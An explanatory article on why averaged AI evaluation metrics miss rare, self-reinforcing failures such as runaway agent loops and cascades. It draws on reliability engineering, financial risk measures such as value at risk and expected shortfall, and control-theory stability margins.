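# Good average performance metrics that hide rare destabilizing episodes in AI systems

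## What an average score reports and what it can hide

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually report a system's performance as an average, such as the share of tasks it completes or games it wins. Averages are easy to compute and compare, and they reflect many real differences in quality, but they are a poor guide to rare events. An AI system can finish nearly every task and still, once in several thousand attempts, fall into self-reinforcing behaviour. For example, it might repeat the same paid request all night, or send a wrong figure to another program, which acts on it and passes on a worse error.

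The problem is older than AI. Power grids and stock markets behave normally on almost every day of the year, but both have had days when a small disturbance grew into a blackout or a crash. Engineers and financial analysts have methods for measuring how close a system is to such a day, and some of those methods may carry over to AI. They are needed more now because many AI systems do more than answer questions. They take actions, read the results and act again, so an error in one step can affect later steps.

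### The basic averages

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent as a system that plans and acts toward goals with little human input. Most current agents consist of a language model and a layer of software around it. At each step the model writes text. If the text calls for a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, the software runs the tool and returns the result or error message to the model. This may repeat for a handful of steps or for thousands, until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

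A run is one attempt by a system at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and explains that one is not enough because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. So testers collect many runs and take the mean of the results.

Average scores measure different things in different systems. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, each run earns a number called the reward. A simulated delivery robot that earns 8, 10 and 6 points in three runs has a mean reward of 8. For agents, the usual summary is the success rate, the share of runs that meet the task's criteria. An agent that books the right flight in 98 of 100 runs has a success rate of 98%. A win rate is the share of contests a system wins, so a chess program that wins 70 of 100 games has a win rate of 70%. Arena, a website that ranks AI models,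 uses a looser kind of contest in which people compare the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a benchmark average combines the scores from several benchmarks. For example, scores of 90, 70 and 50 on three equally weighted benchmarks average 70. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, produces a prominent benchmark average called the Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index combines nine benchmarks, with more than 5,000 tasks and questions in total, into one number. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each carry a quarter of the weight.

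One stricter summary, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. It penalizes inconsistency but still records each run only as a pass or a fail.

### Errors that end and errors that grow

An ordinary rare error does not make further errors more likely. If an agent misreads a date and books a hotel for the wrong night, the next booking is no more likely to go wrong. Such an error can still be serious, since one mistaken command can erase valuable data. A destabilizing episode is a rare stretch of behaviour in which each step makes the next bad step more likely or larger, so harm increases until something outside stops it.

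Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large computer services running, shows how retries can turn a small overload into a lasting failure. In its example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second, but its clients send 10,100, an overload of 1%. The server rejects the extra 100, and a second later the clients send those again along with another 10,100 new requests. Now 200 fail, and a second after that 300, although the rate of new requests has not changed. The failures may continue even after the clients cut their traffic to 9,000 requests a second, which the server could once have handled easily, because rejecting all the repeated requests can itself use up the server's capacity.

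Destabilizing episodes in AI systems come in three main kinds. In a runaway loop, an agent keeps repeating calls or steps with no effective stopping limit. For example, an agent trying to reserve a meeting room might get the reply "try again later" from the calendar program and keep trying all weekend. It adds every reply to the text it sends to the language model, so each attempt costs a little more than the last. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop and distinguishes it from healthy repetition. All agents work by looping, and the danger arises when no limit covers the particular path that repeats. A developer may have left the limit out or put it in the wrong place, for instance by allowing an agent ten steps but letting a supervising agent restart it as often as it likes.

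A cascade is an episode in which one failure causes failures in other tools, agents or services. Suppose an online shop's pricing tool starts to return prices in cents instead of dollars. The agent that updates the website then lists everything at a hundred times its price, and sales stop. A purchasing agent responds to the lack of sales by cancelling the next deliveries, and a scheduling agent responds to the lack of deliveries by cancelling the warehouse shifts. The shop now has no incoming stock and no warehouse staff, even though only the pricing tool malfunctioned and each agent responded sensibly to the data it received.

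The remaining kind is the growing feedback loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that it can dampen behaviour as well as amplify it. Suppose an agent orders stock based on past demand, but the company's demand figures mistakenly include the agent's own orders. One week it orders 100 units too many. If its forecasts react strongly to the figures, the surplus might grow to 120 units the next week and 144 the week after, reaching about 620 ten weeks after the mistake. If they react weakly, the surplus might shrink to 80 units, then 64, and nobody would notice. Control engineers call the multiplying factor the loop gain, which is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

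One kind of episode can lead to another. For example, a runaway loop that floods a shared service with requests can start a cascade among everything else that depends on the service.

### How an average misses an episode

An average score can hide a rare destabilizing episode because of what the metric counts, how many runs the testers make, what the test environment allows to happen, or whether copies of the same system fail together.

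Most metrics give a failed run a score of zero and can't go lower, however much damage the run did. As Kirgis and colleagues observe, a coding agent that makes a minor syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project's code look identical in a test that tracks only final success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point with a database agent that might return results in the wrong order, which is a nuisance, or issue an unintended command to delete records, which does severe harm. Some benchmarks do penalize harmful actions. In AutomationBench-AA, a part of the Intelligence Index that tests agents in simulated business software, an agent earns no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails. But an agent that does nothing and meets none of the objectives also scores zero.

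Suppose two agents maintain company databases, and each fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, for a success rate of 98%. Every failure of agent A wastes about a dollar of computing time, and so do 19 of agent B's failures. In its other failed run, agent B deletes a table to clear an error in it. That breaks the tables that depend on it, so the agent deletes those too, and continues until the database is empty. The owner pays $50,000 to restore it. On average, failures cost agent A's owner about two cents per run and agent B's owner about $50.

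The comparison also shows that averaging is only part of the problem. The true expected cost of a run averages over everything the agent might do, weighted by likelihood, so it includes the tail, the small share of runs with the worst outcomes. An owner who knew that figure could tell the two agents apart. The success rate doesn't distinguish them because it averages the wrong quantity. A published cost average may not help either. The cost per task that Artificial Analysis (2026) reports is the total cost of running a model through the Index, divided by the number of tasks. It covers the use of the model but not any damage the model's actions might do to a database.

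Averaging itself also hides how losses are spread across runs. An agent that wastes $50 on every run has almost the same expected cost as agent B, but its owner can budget for it far more easily. Expected shortfall, the average loss within a stated worst percentage of cases, differs between the two. Grading failures by severity also helps, but the grades can again limit how much the worst failures count. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium and high severity. The worst possible violation therefore counts only four times as much as a trivial one, even if it costs a million times as much. They seem aware of the general problem, since they keep their safety score out of the overall reliability average and treat it as a hard constraint.

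Even a perfect measure of cost covers only what happens during the test. If agent B empties a database once in 1,000 runs, a tester who makes 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and will conclude that failures cost two cents per run. A tester who sees it once will estimate $500 per run, ten times the true figure. Real tests are often about this size. In the Intelligence Index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks with three runs each, and those 198 runs would miss an event with a one-in-1,000 chance per run about four times in five. The 657 single runs of AutomationBench-AA would miss it about half the time. Repeated runs also help less if an unusual input sets off the episode, because running the same 66 tasks three times tests only 66 inputs.

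Small tests are still useful for deciding whether this week's version of an agent is better than last week's. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect. But a test of that size is very unlikely to catch an event that happens once in a thousand runs, and such an event would happen about ten times a day in a product that handles 10,000 runs daily.

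More runs would not help if the test prevents errors from growing, as tests commonly do, usually for good reasons. Anthropic recommends starting every run from a clean environment, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. But the reset also removes any damage the previous run did, so the next run never receives it as input. If the stock-ordering agent were tested one week at a time on fresh figures, it would occasionally order 100 units too many but would never reach 120.

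AA-Briefcase, another part of the Intelligence Index, simulates office projects that last several weeks, but models complete each task in an independent run and do not carry over their own earlier work. For later weeks, they may receive standard reference files, which are the same for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but it also prevents a mistake in week one from affecting week two. The agent has no internet access and at most 500 turns per task. AutomationBench-AA allows only 50, so a loop that would otherwise run all weekend stops at turn 50, and the model loses at most the credit for one task. That result is a fair guide to deployment only if the deployed agent has a similar limit, placed where it would stop such a loop.

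Safety tests also usually isolate the agent. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 use a sandbox, an enclosed environment that keeps an agent's actions away from real systems. This is sensible, because testing for cascades on a working system such as a bank's could cause real harm, but a cascade has very little to spread through in a sandbox with one agent and a few simulated tools.

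Finally, an average per copy can hide whether many copies of a system fail at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a customer-service agent, and each is down 1% of the time. If the copies fail independently, about ten are down at any moment and the other 990 take over their work. If they fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty update to the model they all use, all 1,000 may be down for the same one hour in every hundred. Average availability is 99% per copy in both cases, but in the second no copies are left to take over the work. Customers who keep trying to get through may also overload the service when it returns, as the retries did in Google's example.

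Copies of a system can also contribute to serious harm across a network while each one functions properly, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes. The paper gives the example of trading programs with similar strategies that all sell on the same signal. If several thousand sell in the same second, they can move the price enough to trigger more selling. Using models from different companies may protect against this less than expected, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Because a success rate includes only the total, an operator has to record which copies failed and when to find out whether failures coincide.

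## Counting and weighing rare failures in reliability engineering and finance

Reliability engineers and financial analysts were estimating rare, costly failures long before AI agents existed. Engineers mostly count the failures, while analysts mostly measure the losses. In an invented log that illustrates both approaches, an operator runs an agent 1,000 times and records the cost of each run. Of these runs, 990 cost $1 each, nine cost $10 each because the agent repeats some of its work, and one costs $5,000 because the agent enters a runaway loop. The mean cost is $6.08, although no run costs close to that. The median, the middle value when the runs are sorted by cost, is $1.

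### The rule of three

A random sample of 100 of these runs will miss the $5,000 run about 90% of the time. The sample then has a mean of about $1.08 and contains no serious failure. Such a clean record is weak evidence that serious failures don't occur.

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of a serious failure and that no run affects another. The probability of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes, so a tester can look for the value of p at which the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

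(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failure occurs in n independent trials. After 100 clean runs, the bound is 3%, which is 30 times the true rate in the log. After 1,000, it would be 0.3%.

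The bound means that if the failure rate were any higher than 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no disastrous complications in 50 operations can rule out a risk above 6%, but not risks much lower than that.

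The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated runs of the same benchmark task may not be independent. If all 198 runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0 finished without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5% for failures that occur at random, but about 4.5% for failures that depend on the input, because the benchmark has only 66 tasks.

Since n clean runs have probability (1 − p)^n, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run, a million runs give about a 63% chance of seeing it. People often expect a figure nearer 100% because the expected number of failures is one, but that number is an average over a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one failure takes about 3/p runs, or three million here. A product with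 10,000 runs a day reaches that number in about ten months.

### Failure rates too low to test

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

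That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 deaths would be expected. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles, or 225 years of driving for the same fleet, would have only an even chance of detecting the difference.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, objected to counting deaths because seat belts and air bags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. Testers could count crashes instead, and about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016), replying in the same discussion, added that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

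Data since then support Bishop on crashes but don't settle the question of deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. The company still considers that too little to test for a difference in fatal crashes. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes an independent study that covered about 50 million of those miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The study's Austin sample was so small that Waymo's overall crash rate there came out 4% higher than the human rate, compared with 68% lower across all four cities studied.

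Bishop's shortcut works for cars because the common event, a crash, has to happen before the rare one, a death in a crash. An agent's ordinary errors may have little to do with its runaway loops. For example, fewer wrong dates in hotel bookings would be weak evidence that the agent stops when it should. Extrapolating from mild failures to severe ones is sometimes possible, but it requires assumptions about how the two are related.

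Aircraft software poses a harder version of the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Large fleets fly enough hours for such strict requirements to matter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

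According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the limit. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each of those that remain causes failures very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault,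 so strictly speaking the record of failure-free operation starts again after every change. This makes it hard to build a long record for AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Waymo pools the miles of many software releases to get enough data, which measures the service as a whole but not its latest version.

Many agents are in one respect easier to test than aircraft, because they handle a modest number of tasks a day and can run in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that testing time depends heavily on how often a system receives an input in service and how quickly a tester can try one. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. A system that received one a month and took a tenth of a second to process it would take only 16 days to test to the same standard. A developer could show that an agent's failure rate is below one in 100,000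 with 300,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $300,000 at $1 a run. But a person or program also has to check the results, which Butler and Finelli note can take far longer than the run itself, and the test environment has to allow the failure to happen.

### Evidence from outside the test

These calculations assume that the tester knows only the test results, but an engineer has usually seen similar systems and knows how this one works. With Bayesian statistics, the engineer can express that knowledge as a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

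The choice of prior matters most when a test finds no failures. Suppose an agent completes 100 clean runs. A tester who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now expect a rate of about 1%. A tester whose prior is equivalent to 1,000 earlier runs on similar agents with one failure should expect about 0.09%, roughly one-eleventh of the first estimate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should be candid rather than conservative and put what they know into the prior. They warn that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions. For example, a hospital that treats the 3% bound from 100 operations without harm as an estimate might reject a new procedure in favour of an old one known to harm 2% of patients, even if the new one is much safer.

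Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning but doubt that it goes far enough for the strictest requirements. After only a thousand hours of failure-free testing, an engineer can expect even odds of a million failure-free hours only if they practically believed in the million before testing. A developer's track record can't easily justify such a belief. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next system will be adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the next system therefore still has a one-in-twelve chance of being inadequate.

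Mathematical proofs help more, but they apply to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the real one. Building several versions and letting them vote helps less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, because an input that defeats one version is likely to be difficult for the others too. Combining all this evidence makes a stronger case than any part alone, though in their judgement not a dramatically stronger one.

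Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, kept the basic argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and the program checking the results was correct. They also gave more weight to the possibility that a simple program has no faults at all, and good design is direct evidence of this. That possibility hardly applies to language models, which make some mistakes on almost any broad set of tasks.

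The most practical response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on a failure rate that can't be proven. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its designers believed. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have a separate safety mechanism. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a spending cap enforced by a different program. The developer then has to show only that the cap works, which is much easier than showing that the agent will never try to overspend.

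### Frequency and severity

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, measured in runs, hours or miles. Its inverse is the mean time between failures. If the operator in the invented log counts every run that costs more than $1 as a failure, the failure rate is 1% and the mean gap between failures is 100 runs. Individual gaps vary, and when failures occur independently at a constant rate, about 63% of gaps are shorter than the mean.

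Miles per crash and crashes per mile hold the same information, but miles per crash is easier to misread. Waymo's page gives an example from a checklist of good practice in crash research. One car improves from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first car's crash rate falls by a quarter and the second's by half.

Failure rates also depend on the unit of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that safety-related failures of flight-control software are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system runs only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers state its probability of failure on demand. For AI agents, failures per run and failures per step can rank two products in opposite orders if one takes many more steps to do the same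 job.

None of these rates includes how bad a failure is, so the nine $10 runs and the $5,000 run in the log count equally. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as a list of everything that can go wrong, with the likelihood and consequences of each item. They objected to reporting only the product of likelihood and consequence, because that treats a frequent small loss and a rare catastrophe as the same thing. They preferred a curve that shows how often losses exceed each size. For the log, the curve would show that 1% of runs cost more than $1 and 0.1% cost more than $10.

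Operators of online services often use a single point on such a curve. A company might promise to answer 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds. This 99th-percentile target is stricter than a target for the average, and it matters most when one task depends on many requests. If a web page needs answers from 100 servers and each is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 63% of page loads will include at least one slow answer. The same calculation applies to an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a run.

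A percentile target still doesn't limit how bad the results beyond it can be. The 99th-percentile cost in the log is $1, so a promise that 99% of runs will cost no more than $1 would be true even if the runaway loop had cost $5 million.

### Value at risk, expected shortfall and drawdown

In finance, a percentile of this kind is called value at risk, the loss that only a stated share of cases exceed. In the log, value at risk is $1 at the 99% level, since exactly ten of the 1,000 runs cost more, and $10 at the 99.9% level. Banks adopted the measure in the 1990s because it expressed the risk of a whole trading portfolio as one sum of money. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use it to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

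Traders can abuse value at risk by taking on large losses that are too rare for it to capture. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a rare event, earning $10,000 on most days and losing $50 million on one day in 200. The trader loses about $240,000 a day on average. Yet the large loss occurs on only 0.5% of days, so value at risk at the 99% level shows no loss.

Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst cases, taken as a chosen percentage of all cases. The worst 1% of the log contains nine runs that cost $10 each and one that cost $5,000, so the expected shortfall is $5,090 divided by ten, or $509. The result depends heavily on the percentage chosen. It is about $103 for the worst 5% and $5,000 for the worst 0.1%. If the runaway loop had cost ten times as much, the measures would have changed as follows.

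| Measure | Costliest run is $5,000 | Costliest run is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 | $1 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $1 | $1 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | $10 | $10 |
| Mean | $6.08 | $51.08 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $509 | $5,009 |

The mean also increases with the larger loss. But an agent that costs exactly $6.08 every time would have the same mean as the agent in the log and an expected shortfall of only $6.08, instead of $509.

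During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks' trading losses far exceeded their value at risk. The Basel Committee proposed replacing this measure with expected shortfall in 2012, mainly because value at risk does not reflect the size of losses beyond its threshold. It adopted the change in 2016, and national regulators have implemented it at different speeds. The new measure averages losses over the worst 2.5% of cases. If losses follow a bell curve, this gives almost the same result as the old measure (2.34 standard deviations instead of 2.33), so only banks whose losses are more extreme than a bell curve implies have to hold noticeably more capital.

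Value at risk can also penalize spreading risk. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.9% chance of losing $5,000 and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 99% value at risk of zero, but together they have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint value at risk is $5,000. Expected shortfall at 1% avoids this problem because it is $4,500 for each agent alone and about $5,040 for the pair, well below the $9,000 sum.

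Expected shortfall is harder to check in practice than value at risk. To check a 99% value at risk, a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded it, which should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Expected shortfall is an average of rare losses, and a year may contain too few of them to check it. The Basel rules therefore still use value at risk to test whether a bank's model is working.

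Unlike either of these measures, maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a high point in an account to a later low point, depends on the order in which losses occur. Suppose an operator earns $8 each time an agent runs, and that 990 runs cost $1 each and another ten cost $500 each. If the expensive runs are 100 runs apart, the operator earns back each loss of $492 before the next, and the maximum drawdown is $492. If they come in a row, it is $4,920. The mean and the expected shortfall are the same either way. Since a destabilizing episode is by definition a series of losses in which one leads to the next, drawdown can reveal something the other measures miss. But an account has only one history, and a longer history gives more opportunity for a large fall, so drawdowns from records of different lengths are hard to compare.

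### Heavy tails

How much value at risk leaves out depends on the shape of the tail. Under a bell curve, about 2.3% of cases lie more than two standard deviations above the mean and only 0.003% lie more than four above it, so doubling the distance makes an event about 700 times rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, losses become rare much more slowly as they grow. In a power law, one common kind, doubling the size of a loss always divides its frequency by the same number. With an exponent of 1.5, that number is about 2.8, whether the loss doubles from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million. At the 99% level, expected shortfall is about 15% higher than value at risk under a bell curve and three times as high under this power law.

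Self-reinforcing failures can produce heavy tails. Suppose an episode starts with a loss of $1 and, after each step, has a 40% chance of continuing and doubling the loss. Most episodes end at $1, and the average final loss is only $3. But about one in 9,500 reaches $1,024 or more, because ten doublings in a row have a probability of 0.4^10. The losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. If the chance of continuing rises to 50%, the average becomes infinite, because each further doubling halves the probability and doubles the loss. In reality, something eventually stops the growth, such as an empty bank account, so the average is finite. But its size depends mostly on where that limit lies, and the mild episodes contain no information about it.

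A tail estimate is usually noisier than a mean because it uses less of the data. In a log of 1,000 runs, every run contributes to the mean, but only ten contribute to the expected shortfall of the worst 1%. Estimating that shortfall as precisely as the mean takes about 21 times as many runs, even if losses follow a bell curve, where extreme losses are very rare.

Small samples can be useless when losses have a heavy tail. The worst 1% of a 100-run sample is a single run. If the agent in the log behaves as its 1,000 runs suggest, that run will cost $1 about 37% of the time, $10 about 54% of the time and $5,000 the rest of the time, so the estimate will never be near $509. The sample mean does little better, because one run accounts for 82% of the log's total cost. It is usually about $1.08, and about one time in ten it is around $51. To estimate the mean to within 10%, the operator would need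 roughly 260,000 runs. More data also helps more slowly than usual when losses follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halving the error in a mean normally takes four times as many runs, but with an exponent of 1.5 it takes eight times as many.

### Many copies, or one copy over time

Even an exact mean can mislead someone who depends on a single system. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) illustrates this with a coin game in which heads increases a player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The average toss gains 5%, so if many people start with $100 and each toss the coin 100 times, their average wealth should grow to about $13,000. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a 10% loss. The typical player ends with about 50 cents, and only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. A few players who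 toss unusually many heads hold almost all the money.

Physicists call the average over many copies of a system at one time an ensemble average, and the average for one copy over a long period a time average. A quantity is ergodic if the two are equal. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because gains and losses multiply. Peters argues that economists have relied on ensemble averages where time averages matter, and that distinguishing the two resolves many puzzles about how people respond to risk.

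Several economists reject this. Toda (2023) complains that Peters never defines the economic problem the theory is supposed to solve. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that standard theory already has an answer to the coin game. Economists commonly assume that people value each doubling of their wealth equally, which makes the value of money logarithmic. A person with such preferences would refuse to play, because the average logarithm of wealth falls with every toss even while average wealth rises.

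Farmer's point is a serious objection to Peters's criticism of economics, but it does not change the arithmetic of the game. Under both accounts, the player should decline the game. They differ over whether the reason is the player's attitude to risk or how wealth grows over time. An operator deciding how to run an agent can use the distinction between the two averages without settling which explanation is right.

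In the invented log, costs add up instead of multiplying, so a large company can treat $6.08 as its long-run cost per run. A small company may go bankrupt before its costs average out. Suppose its owner has $3,000 in reserve and earns $8 a run. Over the 1,000 runs, the business should make a profit of $1,920. But if the $5,000 run comes among roughly the first 285, the reserve and the earnings so far can't cover it, and the business fails before it can complete the remaining runs. If the bad run is equally likely to come at any point, more than a quarter of such owners go bankrupt, even though the agent is profitable on average.

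## How control theory measures closeness to instability

Failure counts and loss averages reflect only failures or losses that have already happened. Control engineers, who design thermostats, autopilots and other self-correcting systems, can often estimate how close a system is to instability while it still works well. They look at how quickly the effects of small disturbances die out, and how much stronger the system's response could get before those effects persisted or grew.

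### Loop gain and the branching ratio

In a loop with gain g, a disturbance of size 1 has size g after one trip, g² after two and g^n after n. It dies out if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1, which is why the stock-ordering agent's surplus shrank at a gain of 0.8 and grew at 1.2. Over all its trips, the effects of a shrinking disturbance add up to 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g).

The same arithmetic applies to cascades, with the branching ratio R in place of the loop gain. One initial failure causes R further failures on average, and each of those starts a cascade of the same average size. The average total is therefore T = 1 + R × T, so T = 1/(1 − R). An R of 0.5 gives two failures in total for each initial one, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives 100. At R = 1 the average is infinite, and above 1 some cascades never stop on their own.

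This is hard to see in typical cascades. Suppose R is 0.99 and the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. More than half of all cascades then end after one or two failures. Fewer than 2% contain more than 1,000 failures, but these account for about three-quarters of all failures. If the operator lowered R to 0.9, the average cascade would shrink from 100 failures to ten, but the median would stay at two.

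### Queues near capacity

A queue behaves similarly as its load nears its capacity. Suppose a tool handles requests one at a time, taking one second on average, and that arrivals and handling times vary randomly. In the standard model, the average time from request to answer is one second divided by (1 − load), where load is the arrival rate as a share of capacity. This average is 2 seconds at 50% load, 10 seconds at 90% and 100 seconds at 99%. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing.

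Most of this range looks safe. Raising the load from 10% to 20% adds about 0.14 seconds to the average, whereas raising it from 98% to 99% adds 50 seconds. The success rate is even less informative. It is 100% at both 10% and 99% load, because the tool eventually answers every request at any load below capacity. Delays can also grow this way when people answer the requests, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many of Waymo's driverless taxis to ask remote staff for confirmation at once.

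### Stability margins

Engineers express closeness to instability as a margin. The gain margin is the factor by which a loop's gain can increase before the loop becomes unstable, so a loop with a gain of 0.8 has a gain margin of 1.25.

The phase margin is the extra delay that a loop can tolerate. Engineers state it as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. Delay matters because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the system the wrong way. Suppose a warehouse agent places its orders each week to remove 80% of any surplus or shortage. With current stock figures, a surplus of 100 units falls to 20 after one week and 4 after two. If the agent applies the same rule to figures that are a week old, the stock swings between surplus and shortage, but the swings shrink. With figures two weeks old, the surplus of 100 turns into a shortage of 156 and then a surplus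 of 215, and the swings keep growing.

Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a more general idea. A system at rest is stable in this sense if, for any chosen distance, a small enough push keeps it within that distance of rest. To prove stability, an engineer looks for a quantity that behaves like energy and never increases as the system moves. For a ball rolling in a bowl, this quantity is the ball's total energy. The proof covers every push within some region, so the engineer doesn't have to simulate each one, but the region may be small. For example, a ball in a shallow dip at the top of a hill returns after a gentle push but rolls down the hill after a harder one.

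A disturbance in a stable system can also grow for a while before it shrinks, as *False Fixed Points* (2025) points out in a discussion of language models. Suppose two tools each halve their own error at every step, but the second also adds ten times its error to the first tool's. If the first tool starts with no error and the second with an error of 1, the first tool's error rises to 10, stays there for another step and then declines. The system is stable, but a tenfold error may be enough to trigger a harmful action.

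### The best average with almost no margin

In 1978 John Doyle proved that a controller can have the best possible average performance and almost no stability margin. He studied the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, a standard design for systems that follow known linear equations and are subject to Gaussian noise. It minimizes the long-run average of a combination of squared error and squared control effort. One part of the controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and another acts on that estimate.

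Engineers already knew that a controller has generous margins if it can measure the whole state exactly and so needs no estimator. The loop stays stable when the controller's actions have at least half the effect the designer assumed, with no upper limit, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Doyle used a counterexample with only two state variables to show that the full LQG controller, which includes an estimator, has no guaranteed margin.

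Let q be the weight that the designer puts on errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the noise that disturbs the system. Doyle's loop becomes unstable if the controller's actions are stronger than the designer assumed by more than a fraction 1/(f × d), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The limit is 5.6% when q and σ are both 1, 0.7% when both are 100, and less than 0.01% when both are 10,000. When q and σ are large, actions slightly weaker than assumed also make the loop unstable. LQG controllers therefore have no guaranteed margin, however small. Demanding smaller errors means a larger q, which also makes the loop in this example more fragile.

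This result shows that a system can have a good average and still be close to instability, even when the average is free of the usual flaws. A success rate may count the wrong thing, and a test may have too few runs or prevent errors from growing. Here the average measures the cost the designer cares about, covers an unlimited period, and is as low as any controller can make it. But it describes only the system that the designer assumed. That system could perform excellently through years of testing, yet if wear or a new part then made the controls 6% stronger, its errors would grow without limit.

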